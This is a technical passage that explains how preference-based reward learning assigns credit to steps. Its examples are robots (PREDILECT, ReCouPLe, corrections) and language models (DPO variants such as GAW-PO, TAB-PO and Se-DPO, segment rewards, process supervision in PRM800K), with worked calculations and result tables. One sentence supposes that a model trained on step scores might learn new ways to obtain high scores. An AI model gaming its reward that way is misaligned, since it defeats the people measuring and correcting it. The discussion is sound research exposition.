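The person chooses a clip and can then write why. GPT-4 receives the explanation, a short description of the robot's task and a list of features: distance to the goal, distance to a human, and speed. For each relevant feature, it must report whether the robot did well and whether the feature's value was high or low. One person wrote that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". GPT-4 returned two results:

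- distance to human: positive, high
- speed: positive, low.

A program then measures these features at every step of the preferred clip. For each feature, it finds the fixed-length stretch where the value is highest or lowest, whichever GPT-4 specified. That stretch becomes a *highlight*, marked as good or bad. In this example, the program would mark the stretch furthest from people and the slowest stretch as good.

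The reward model trains on the usual cross-entropy loss plus two terms, one for good highlights and one for bad ones. For a highlight that ends at step j, let

H = r(j) + λ × r(j − 1) + λ² × r(j − 2) + …,

where the sum runs back over the length of the highlight and λ discounts the earlier steps. The full loss is

cross-entropy loss − α₊ × (average H of good highlights) + α₋ × (average H of bad highlights).

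Minimising it raises the rewards in good highlights and lowers them in bad ones. (The paper's formulas have both signs reversed, but its text describes this effect.) If λ is 0.9, the last step of the highlight gets full weight and the step ten places earlier gets 35% of that.

In the corridor, suppose the person prefers A to B and writes that the robot reached the star but didn't need to go so near anyone. GPT-4 should report a low distance to the goal as positive and a low distance to a human as negative. As before, the comparison alone raises the star and the close pass by 0.5 each. If the highlights cover only these two steps and α₊ and α₋ are both 1, the star rises to 1.5 and the close pass falls to −0.5. The reward model now ranks all four clips correctly after one comparison instead of two.

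This works only if the objection outweighs the ordinary push. With α₋ at 0.3, the close pass would still end up with a reward of +0.2. The highlight's push also never fades, unlike the push from a comparison. Holk and colleagues limit the reward for each step to between −1 and 1, so it can't grow indefinitely.

The search can mark the wrong moment even when GPT-4 interprets the sentence correctly. One person wrote "Did not hit a human", which praises something that didn't happen, so no single step corresponds to it. GPT-4 translated it as a high distance to humans, and the program marks the stretch where the robot was furthest from everybody. That might be an empty part of the corridor rather than the moment when the robot steered around someone.

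### What the explanations added

Holk and colleagues recruited 43 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check. They split the remaining 40 evenly between PREDILECT and a version with comparisons only. Each participant imagined being one of the people in the corridor and judged 20 pairs of videos by their own comfort and by how well the robot reached its goal. This gave 400 comparisons per condition, and both groups started with the same pairs.

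The robot trained with PREDILECT reached a reward of just above 0.8, while the robot trained on comparisons alone reached about 0.6. The paper reports no significance test for this difference. In another run, the researchers used only explanations about safety, and the robot kept its distance from people more strongly throughout training than the robot trained on comparisons alone, which kept its distance less as training went on.

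A human labeller also read the explanations, so the researchers could check GPT-4's translations:

| Part of the translation | Accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 86% | 12% |
| Good or bad | 77% | 13% |
| High or low | 80% | 8% |

These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 35 items, so they are rough. A missed feature does little harm because the learner still has the comparison, but an invented feature is worse because it highlights something the person never mentioned. Holk and colleagues found that most of GPT-4's errors still agreed with the robot's general goal, which their prompt described. This makes the errors less damaging in a corridor, but it also means that some of the "explanation" came from the prompt, so a person with unusual wishes would benefit less.

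The wording of the question may matter too. People answered "Please describe why you preferred video A/B", which invites praise for the preferred clip. In the paper's printed examples, only one of the eight results GPT-4 returned was negative. But the method is motivated by flaws in preferred clips, and asking "What was wrong with the video you chose?" might reveal more of them.

The researchers also ran simulations in which a script with a 10% error rate supplied comparisons and highlights. With 200 comparisons, PREDILECT learned faster than the standard method did with 400. In Cheetah, a simulated running robot, it reached a score of 2,378. Training on highlights without the comparison loss reached only 635, or 968 with twice as many queries, so highlights can't replace comparisons. The script's explanations in Cheetah concerned forward speed, which makes up almost all of the true reward,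 so they were probably more helpful than most people's would be.

People can also mark the good and bad parts directly. *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Holk, 2025) describes letting users highlight parts of the trajectory. *Tell Me Why* (Karalus, 2024) similarly combines preferences with explanations of individual steps. Direct marks need no language model or list of features, and they can show an event that nobody thought to measure. But they don't show what was wrong with the marked part. If a robot brushes past somebody while turning quickly, a mark on that moment could refer to the contact or the turn, and the learner has to infer which.

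### A reason as a direction

ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, uses the reason given for a preference to find which feature of a clip mattered, rather than which moment. A network turns each clip into a vector φ by combining vectors for its steps. A language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The clip's score is φ · θ.

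The method splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ(along) = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) × ψ, and φ(rest) = φ − φ(along).

Suppose ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). A preferred clip with φ = (3, 2) scores 2.4 along the reason and 1.2 on the rest. A rejected clip with φ = (1, 1) scores 0.8 and 0.6. The standard loss would use the full gap of 2.2 points to explain the choice, but ReCouPLe uses only the 1.6 points along the reason. In its strict version, a second term penalises the square of the remaining gap, here 0.6² = 0.36. A looser version only encourages the gap along the reason to be larger than the remaining gap. A third term keeps the reward from depending on the reason alone.

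If the person prefers A to B "because it reached the star", the strict version should credit the star and keep the credit for the close pass near zero. This prevents false credit, but the robot won't learn that the close pass was bad unless the person mentions it.

The tests used simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often the reward model still preferred the correct clip. The table shows the results for picking up the larger cube. Random guessing would score 50%, and relying entirely on colour would score 0%.

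| Reward model | Two tasks, measured positions | Two tasks, camera images | Four tasks, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from this task only | 54% | 17% | 17% |
| Comparisons from all tasks | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 62% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 63% | 43% | 96% |

The extra tasks matter because the language model never sees the clips, so nothing ties its vector for "the cube is larger" to size in advance. In a single task, the network could place colour along that direction and still explain every comparison. In the tests, however, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, while the reason stayed the same. The shared reason let the learner use comparisons from one task as counterexamples in another, which left size as the simplest feature that could explain the choices in every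 task.

Other tests address the effort of collecting reasons. When only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason, the strict version still scored 78% on picking up the larger cube from measured positions. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised its accuracy from 82% to 87%, so the method didn't depend on exact wording. On a new robot-arm task that had no comparisons of its own, it scored 66%, while learning from comparisons alone scored 55%.

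A script wrote the reasons in all of these experiments, and no people took part. In the cube tasks, the reasons were always true and complete. In the robot-arm tests, the script picked a reason at random but was more likely to pick the part of the true reward that differed most between the clips. A person might give a less important reason because it is easier to put into words.

### Reasons as tags

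Nayak and colleagues collected reasons in a simpler form. For 350 pairs of clips of a robot driving off-road, people chose the better clip and picked their reasons from a list of tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". A small network turns each step into an internal summary. One output predicts the step's reward from that summary, and another predicts the tags from the average summary over the clip.

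The tags therefore affect the reward only indirectly. Learning to predict "safe clearance" pushes the network to represent obstacles, but no term in the loss requires a higher reward for avoiding them. The tag also doesn't show when the robot kept clear. The method guides the learner less than PREDILECT, which changes the rewards in a particular stretch of the trajectory, but a wrong tag also does less damage.

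The researchers added the learned reward to an ordinary reward for reaching the goal, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. They also tested the penalty for large rewards and sudden changes between steps, which requires no extra human input. Three annotators judged the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced it.

| Training of the reward model | Success (weight 0.1 / 0.2) | Preference rate in blind tests (weight 0.1 / 0.2) |
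|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| With tags | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
| With the penalty | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| With both | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

Tags helped, but the penalty helped at least as much and required no annotation time. Adding tags to the penalty improved success at one weight and reduced it at the other. In the corridor, a penalty on squared rewards favoured the wrong division of credit, so the penalty may have succeeded here by making the reward easier to train on. The tags may have helped for the same reason. Shuffling the tags between clips before training would show whether their content mattered.

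### The moment a person steps in

A person supervising a robot can also interrupt and correct it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) treats a physical correction as a comparison: the corrected snippet should score higher than both the snippet it replaced and slightly altered versions of the correction. The comparison covers only the part the person changed, so the rest of the trajectory gets no credit or blame.

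Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the time at which the person stepped in. They analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who had watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. From each correction, they made two sets of comparisons:

- **After the interruption.** They matched 30 points along the corrected path with 30 points along the path the robot had planned. At each point, the corrected path should have the higher value.
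- **Before the interruption.** They assumed that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse to the person until they stepped in, so each moment should have a lower value than the one before.

In another version, inspired by the peak-end rule, the value first rises to a peak and then falls. A program estimated where the peak was, trained on the resulting comparisons, and then estimated the peak again.

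The researchers couldn't observe what people valued, so they used two indirect tests. In the first, the learned values had to reveal where the person wanted the object, and the error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution centred on the true location. In the second, they had to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The table shows results from the stage at which the researchers chose their settings:

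| Source of the comparisons | Error in the goal | Error in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected path against whole planned path | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Matching points on the two paths | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the interruption | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

Comparing matching points reduced the error in the goal tenfold relative to using one verdict on the whole path. This gain came directly from assigning credit more finely and required no extra work from the person. The moments before the interruption were better for predicting when it would happen. A model that combined matching points with steady decline did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had never seen. Shuffling the learned values in time made its predictions worse, so the model was using their order.

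Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the values to train a robot, so the study doesn't show that they would make a robot behave better. Their training also used the true location of the goal, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have. Steady decline predicted the timing best, but it can't be right for every step. If the robot drives well for ten seconds and then veers towards somebody, this assumption lowers the value of the good driving too.

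### Where each kind of input fails

| What the person does | Extra effort | What the learner gets | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides a trajectory into good and bad parts | A few marks per trajectory | A label for every step | The person marks what they dislike, not what the robot should have done differently |
| Writes an explanation that a program turns into a highlight | A sentence | A feature and a stretch of steps | The program misreads the text or finds the wrong stretch |
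| Gives a reason that sets a direction | A sentence | A feature | The learner links the reason to the wrong feature |
| Ticks tags | A few clicks | A feature, loosely tied to reward | The list lacks the real reason |
| Corrects the robot | A physical movement | A better alternative and a time | The person reacts late |

Explanations may be unreliable because people don't always know why they chose. In Holk and colleagues' study, people left the text box blank after 39% of their choices. They had been told to do this when unsure, which probably prevented some invented reasons. Cui and Niekum tested labels with up to 40% errors and found that trusting each label less improved the results. But the errors in their test were random, and random errors average out. If many people praise a robot's speed when they actually liked the smooth ride, more explanations will strengthen the mistake.

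A fixed list of features limits what people can say. If somebody objects to a robot's jerky turns and the list contains only distances and speed, PREDILECT should use the comparison alone. But GPT-4 might report "speed" instead, and speed was the feature it misread most often. ReCouPLe accepts any reason, but its network must still be able to detect the relevant feature in the clip.

The cause of a preference isn't always confined to one moment. If a robot follows someone too closely for a whole clip, PREDILECT marks only the closest stretch. This does less harm when the reward model takes distance as an input, because lowering the reward for that stretch also lowers it at similar distances elsewhere. Dividing the trajectory by hand works better in this case, since a person can label the whole clip "bad". Neither method suits a complaint such as "it took three unnecessary detours", when any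 one detour would have been fine.

Reaction time delays the feedback that people give while the robot is moving. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) notes the appeal of feedback that takes only a well-timed button press, with no need to go back and mark the trajectory. But Wang and Fitzgerald's data has ten steps per second, so a person who takes one second to react stops the robot ten steps late. If the robot has begun to move away from somebody by then, the assumption of steady decline gives those sensible steps the lowest values. Marking a recording afterwards avoids this problem but takes longer.

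### Equal numbers of comparisons, unequal time

None of these studies gave people equal time with and without explanations. Holk and colleagues had participants in both groups make 20 comparisons each, but one group also had to write explanations, roughly 210 in total judging by the reported percentages. They acknowledge that their baseline used preferences only. If each explanation took 20 seconds, the writing added about 70 minutes. In that time, the other group could have made another 280 comparisons at 15 seconds each, or 850 or more at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. With those extra comparisons, the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 might have narrowed or disappeared.

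In the Cheetah and Reacher simulations, PREDILECT learned faster with half as many comparisons, so each comparison with an explanation was at least as useful as two without. As a rough estimate, then, asking for an explanation clearly saves time only if giving it takes no longer than making another comparison. Few people can type a sentence that fast, though they might be able to say one or tick a box.

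Spending more time on comparisons helps little if they all share the same confound. In the cube tasks, the larger cube was always the same colour, so going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely improved the standard methods. The strict version of ReCouPLe kept improving and reached 91% on picking up the larger cube. An explanation can therefore be worthwhile even if it is slow to give. But an engineer who already suspects colour can get the same information by recording a few clips with the colours swapped, so explanations are most useful when nobody has anticipated the confusion.

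People also don't have to give a reason for every comparison. In the cube tasks, reasons for a quarter of the pairs preserved most of the benefit, so an engineer could ask for one only when several reward models credit different steps. A fair trial would give two groups of people the same amount of time, let one group explain a few of its choices, and compare the robots trained on their answers.

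## Language models trained on comparisons of whole responses

A rater who compares two answers from a language model often has to choose between two flawed texts. The preferred answer may contain a false sentence, and the rejected one may be mostly right. Wu et al. (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, note that an overall judgement doesn't show which parts of a long text contain which errors. They also cite earlier research in which annotators struggled to compare outputs reliably when each had a different mix of faults.

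In the terms used for the robot, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and the trajectory is the whole response. A response of 300 tokens therefore has 300 candidate steps.

### Two training routes

One route follows Christiano and colleagues. A reward model reads a prompt x and a complete response y, gives the response a single score r(x, y), and trains on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise the average of

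r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to the response, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from that copy. The response gets a score only when it is complete, so the algorithm has to spread that score over all the tokens.

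The other route, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. The policy that maximises the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

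Both responses answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. The difference contains only the probabilities of the language model and its frozen copy, so training can fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. For each token, let

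ℓ = log(π(token | text before it) / π_ref(token | text before it)).

With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the DPO loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β × [sum of ℓ over the preferred response − sum of ℓ over the rejected response]).

This is the loss from the robot experiments, with β × ℓ as the reward for each step. As in those experiments, every step gets an equal push. If p is the probability the current model implies for the rater's choice, training pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response with strength β(1 − p) and pushes down the log-probability of every token in the rejected response with the same strength.

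Reinforcement learning has more chances than basic DPO to correct a mistake in a preferred answer. During reinforcement learning, the language model generates new responses, which may include a version of that answer without its false sentence. If the reward model scores this version higher, the language model will learn from it. Basic DPO trains only on a fixed set of response pairs.

### A calculation with one wrong step

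Suppose the prompt asks how much change someone gets from $50 after buying six tickets at $4 each. The preferred answer is "6 × 4 = 24. 50 − 24 = 26. The change is $26." The rejected answer is "6 × 4 = 24. 50 − 24 = 36. The change is $36." Assume each number, word and symbol is one token and β is 0.1. At the start of training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so every ℓ is 0, p is 0.5 and the push is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

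| Part of the answer | Tokens | Push in the preferred answer | Push in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 4 = 24. 50 − 24 = | 10 | +0.05 each | −0.05 each |
| 26 or 36 | 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| . The change is $ | 5 | +0.05 each | −0.05 each |
| 26 or 36 | 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| . | 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The first ten tokens are the same in both answers, so the model gives each of them the same probability in both. The two answers contribute equal and opposite updates to that probability, which cancel exactly. From the eleventh token onwards, the updates need not cancel. The words "The change is" appear in both answers, but they follow 26 in one and 36 in the other, so the model computes their probabilities separately for each answer.

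Only one of the eight remaining tokens in the rejected answer is a mistake. The second 36 correctly reports the result of the previous line, but DPO still makes it less likely. This also slightly trains the model against reporting its own results.

An equal push on two tokens can change the model by different amounts. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) derives the total size of a token's effect on the scores that the network turns into probabilities. It is 2(1 − q), where q is the token's current probability. If the model gave the wrong 36 a probability of 0.3 and the second 36 a probability of 0.98, the sizes are 1.4 and 0.04, so the mistake gets 35 times the update of the copied number. This helps when the wrong step had a low probability, but a mistake with a probability of 0.98 would get as small an update as the copied number.

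Now suppose the preferred answer has the flaw: "6 × 4 = 28. 50 − 24 = 26. The change is $26." A rater who mainly checks the final number will still prefer it to the answer that ends in $36. The two answers first differ at the fifth token, so DPO makes the false 28 more likely and the correct 24 less likely. As with the close pass in the corridor example, only comparisons that separate the false line from the correct ending can undo this.

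### Diluted updates and eroded tokens

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, study a case in which few tokens matter. Their models turn text into structured records, for example by listing the entities in a scientific abstract and the relations between them. Most of the output is brackets, field names and other fixed material. The tokens that determine a scored decision make up 13.4% of the output in SciERC, the scientific task, and 20.0% in PV-Miner, which uses messages between patients and clinicians. The preferred and rejected records often differ in a single label, but every token after that label gets the same push. Fodeh and colleagues call this *gradient dilution*.

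Dutulescu and colleagues also describe *preferred-token erosion*. The DPO loss improves whenever the gap in log-probability between the two responses grows, so it can improve while a correct token becomes less likely. In the ticket example, suppose the probability of 26 falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and the probability of 36 falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The logarithms fall by 0.18 and 1.79, so the gap grows by 1.61 and the loss improves. But the chance of some other wrong number has risen from 10% to 45%. They cite several studies in which preferred responses became less likely during DPO, especially when the two responses differed in only a few tokens.

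TAB-PO adds a second term to the DPO loss, equal to 0.5 times the average of −log q over the preferred tokens whose current probability q is below 0.87. This term raises the probability of uncertain tokens in the preferred record, including those in a shared opening, where the DPO updates cancel. The differences within training pairs are also unusually local. Experts supplied 40% of the pairs, and a program built the rest by making one realistic error in a correct record.

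The tests used six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in F1 on SciERC, relative to the same models after supervised training only. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and invented items. DPOP is a variant of DPO that adds a term for the likelihood of the whole preferred response.

| Method | Change in F1 for relations | Change in F1 for coreference |
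|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| DPOP | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| TAB-PO | +7.9 | +10.1 |

Coreference means recognising that two phrases refer to the same thing. TAB-PO outperformed the best alternative for each model and measure in 39 of 42 comparisons across both tasks.

The gains are large, but they may have little to do with the comparisons. Every preferred record is a correct annotation, so the extra term amounts to more supervised training on the correct tokens that the model finds hardest. Supervised training with that term alone would show how much the comparisons add. Another result suggests that dilution was the smaller problem. When Fodeh and colleagues modified TAB-PO to give extra weight to tokens they knew to be critical, F1 rose only from 46.7 to 47.1 for relations, and from 78.1 to 79.6 for the finest labels in PV-Miner.

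The method also depends on preferred responses being correct throughout. The model probably assigns a low probability to the false 28 in the flawed ticket answer, so TAB-PO would raise that probability more strongly than DPO does.

### Rewards for pieces of a response

Other methods need to find the important tokens without a list of critical fields. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still uses a reward model but gives a reward to each short phrase. A single token is a poor unit for a reward because its meaning is often unclear until later tokens appear.

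A program first cuts each response into segments that roughly match phrases. At every position it measures the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many different tokens could come next. A new segment starts wherever the entropy exceeds 1.75, on the assumption that the middle of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning. The reward model then scores each segment, and the average of these scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. During reinforcement learning, the tokens in a segment share its reward equally.

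Nobody labels the segments, so each still gets an equal share of the push. If a preferred response has ten segments and one is false, the false one gets a tenth of the push, like the rest. As with the robots, only other comparisons can distinguish the false segment from the others.

Yin and colleagues compared several units of reward. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's response over GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts, here with a correction for length. Arena-Hard does the same on 500 difficult requests, with an older version of GPT-4 as the comparison.

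| Unit that gets a reward | Phi3-mini, AlpacaEval 2 | Phi3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6% | 32.8% | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 25.1% | 30.4% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 23.8% | 26.0% |

Two hybrids on Phi3-mini help show where the gain comes from. When the segment model supplied only one overall score per response, the AlpacaEval result was 27.2%, the same as for the ordinary reward model. The segment model's advantage therefore appeared only when the language model received a reward for each segment. When the ordinary reward model scored segments, which it had not been trained to do, the result fell to 14.4%. *PAWS* found a similar mismatch in robotics between the unit used to train a reward and the unit used to apply it.

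Rescaling the rewards mattered more than the choice of unit. Segment rewards tend to have different averages at different places in a response, so Yin and colleagues rescale each reward according to its position. Without rescaling, the segment method reached only 19.6% on AlpacaEval, well below the ordinary method. They examined where the rewards went in only a few examples. In one, the segment model gave consistently low rewards to a sentence that the response kept repeating, while the token model rewarded fragments of words.

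### Protecting the useful parts of a rejected response

GAW-PO is also based on DPO, but it checks how penalising each rejected token would affect the preferred response. A token's *gradient* is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that token more likely. If a rejected token's gradient points the same way as the preferred response's gradient, penalising the token would also make the preferred response less likely.

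A program therefore calculates an alignment score s for each rejected token. It takes the inner product of the token's gradient with that of the paired preferred response, does the same with the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset, and keeps the larger result. The token's weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(s / m)),

where m is the largest absolute score in the same response. The push on the rejected token becomes β(1 − p) × w. Since s / m lies between −1 and 1, the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the most suspicious token gets less than three times the weight of the best-protected one.

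GAW-PO gives every preferred token a weight of 1, so the false 28 in the flawed ticket answer would still get full credit. The weights also affect the shared opening. In the original ticket example, a weight of 0.5 there would leave a net push of +0.025 on each of the ten tokens, whereas plain DPO leaves zero. GAW-PO therefore also adds some ordinary training on preferred text.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 209,000 comparisons. They tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge. The average score was 39.9 before preference training, 41.0 after DPO, 41.3 after TIS-DPO (the second-best method) and 42.0 after GAW-PO. But they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for GAW-PO and a fifth of that for DPO, so some of the one-point gain over DPO may come from the higher learning rate.

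A second experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and varied β. The methods performed similarly when β was high. Lowering β lets a model move further from its frozen copy. As β fell, DPO peaked at about β = 0.02 and then collapsed, while GAW-PO kept improving. At β = 0.002, GAW-PO averaged 47.8, higher than DPO's best result in the experiment. This robustness to low β is a more convincing advantage than the one-point gain. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though later runs on the same data can reuse them.

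### Credit that changes during training

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) take the weights from DPO's own token rewards, β × ℓ. A reward far from zero means that training has made the token much more or much less likely than it was in the frozen copy. They treat a large change as a sign that the token matters to the preference, unless the frozen copy was very unsure at that point, in which case the change may be noise.

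Their theoretical argument assumes that each token's reward is a true value plus independent noise. To keep the total signal fixed with as little noise as possible, the credit for a token should be proportional to

size of its true reward / variance of its noise.

Neither quantity is observable, so Se-DPO uses the size of β × ℓ in place of the first and the entropy of the frozen copy's prediction in place of the second. A very small neural network learns to combine them into credits, which average 1 within each response and multiply the token rewards in the DPO loss. After a short start with ordinary DPO, Se-DPO applies the credits to both responses and recalculates them at every training step.

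The credits changed a great deal. Of the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in one training run, only a third were still in the top 20% at the end. Zhao and colleagues conclude that weights fixed in advance go out of date, and their tests support updating them:

| Method, on Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% |
| Credits frozen after the start | 41.2% | 38.3% |
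| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% |

Se-DPO's responses were about 20% longer than DPO's, but Se-DPO still scored higher on AlpacaEval after a correction for length (47.4% to 38.2%).

These changes make it harder to interpret the credits as an explanation of the judgement, because the comparison and the reason for it stay the same throughout training. A training weight can change and still be useful, since the model needs no further training on a token it has already learned. But Se-DPO gives more credit to tokens whose probability has already moved, so an early error can reinforce itself, much as the attention weights in the Preference Transformer can.

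### Starting the comparison at the first error

It's simpler to avoid comparing the irrelevant parts. Dutulescu and colleagues describe an earlier method, Step-DPO, that does this for reasoning problems. It finds the first incorrect step in a wrong solution, keeps the correct steps before it, and compares a correct continuation with the incorrect one.

For the ticket problem, both texts would begin "6 × 4 = 24. 50 − 24 =", and the comparison would be between 26 and 36. If both continuations stop at the end of that step, the closing sentence isn't compared, so the model isn't penalised for reporting its own result. The same procedure would correct the flawed preferred answer by keeping "6 × 4 =" and preferring 24 to 28, although the original rater preferred the answer with 28.

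This method relies on a person or a strong language model to find the error, rather than inferring it from a comparison of whole responses, and a program then has to generate new continuations from that point. The method also requires a first error, which a failed proof usually has but a letter that is slightly too formal throughout does not.

### What a higher score can show

A method may improve benchmark results by crediting the right tokens, making training more stable, or adding supervised training on good text, and the score alone doesn't show which. The most informative controls come from GAW-PO. With β at 0.002, Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the calculated weights first with a constant weight of 0.489 for every rejected token, and then with random numbers between 0 and 1.

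| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |

Ordinary DPO lost almost all of its performance at this setting, so most of the recovery comes from reducing the penalty on rejected responses, regardless of which tokens have their penalty reduced. The calculated weights did better than equal weights on average, but more than half of that lead comes from HumanEval+. They made no measurable difference in mathematics, where a step is most clearly right or wrong.

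The random weights also vary more than the calculated ones, which stay between 0.27 and 0.73, and this extra variation may itself do damage. Shuffling the calculated weights among the tokens of each response would be a better control, because it would keep their spread and change only which token gets which weight.

Scores on judged conversations can also hide errors in credit assignment. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model scores out of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 7.9 before any preference training, 8.2 after DPO and 6.9 after Se-DPO. In a second Se-DPO run with different training labels, it scored 7.4 overall, including 9.6 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for coding. Zhao and colleagues leave this for future work. One possible explanation is that the method credits the stylistic features that judges reward in open-ended answers and gives too little credit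 to steps that have to be correct.

A direct test would use responses in which people have already marked the error, and measure how often a method assigns the most blame to the marked error. A suitable set of math responses has existed since 2023.

### Labels for every step of a solution

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked each step in solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that was valid but misleading. Before the main phase, annotators had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

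A verdict on the whole solution loses much of the information in the step labels. Only 14% of the solutions reached the correct answer, because the researchers favoured wrong solutions that looked convincing, but 73% of the labelled steps were correct.

Lightman and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model. The outcome model learned to predict whether the final answer was right, and every token in a solution had the same training target, correct or incorrect. The process model learned to predict the label of each step. Its score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that the steps were correct, so one bad step could give the whole solution a low score. For example, steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of about 0.09.

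Annotators stopped at the first wrong step. As a result, both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, which is that everything is right. For a wrong solution, both show that there is a mistake, and the process labels also show where it is.

To compare the models, the researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem, let each reward model pick its favourite, and checked the final answer. The process model's choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a standard test set, well ahead of the outcome model. On newer examination questions, with 100 solutions per question, the results were:

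| Test | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC competitions | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process model, whose training solutions were mostly wrong. A smaller experiment removed this difference by using the large process model to label the same solutions in two ways, step by step and only as a whole. A third set of labels came from checking the final answer.

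Step labels produced the best reward model at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the artificial annotator came second, because the annotator also rejected solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, like the ticket answer with 28 in it. These two kinds of label differ only in whether they locate the error, so the gap between their results estimates how much it helps to know where the mistake is. This is stronger evidence about credit assignment than the benchmark gains from token weights. Choosing convincing wrong solutions for labelling also made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

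Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The study therefore doesn't show whether training on the step scores would improve the model's reasoning or teach it new ways to obtain high scores.

Step labels don't always help either. Lightman and colleagues discuss a 2022 study of school mathematics by Uesato and others, in which outcome and process supervision led to similar rates of wrong answers, although process supervision needed less data. Their own result differed, which they attribute to the amount of labelling, because a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels in their experiment too. Jia and colleagues later weakened the general case for step labels by showing that outcome supervision need not require exponentially more data than process supervision. But their favourable bound doesn't carry over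 to products of steps, and a mathematical solution is close to that case.

The headline score is now more dated than the comparison. In 2026 tests of GAW-PO, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 77% on MATH without a reward model to choose among its answers.

### Marking errors in ordinary prose

People can check mathematics one step at a time. Yin and colleagues argue that labelling each step may not be feasible for summaries or conversations, since there is often no clear standard for judging a single phrase. Wu et al. had shown in 2023 that people can at least mark specific kinds of error, such as false sentences and irrelevant parts of sentences.

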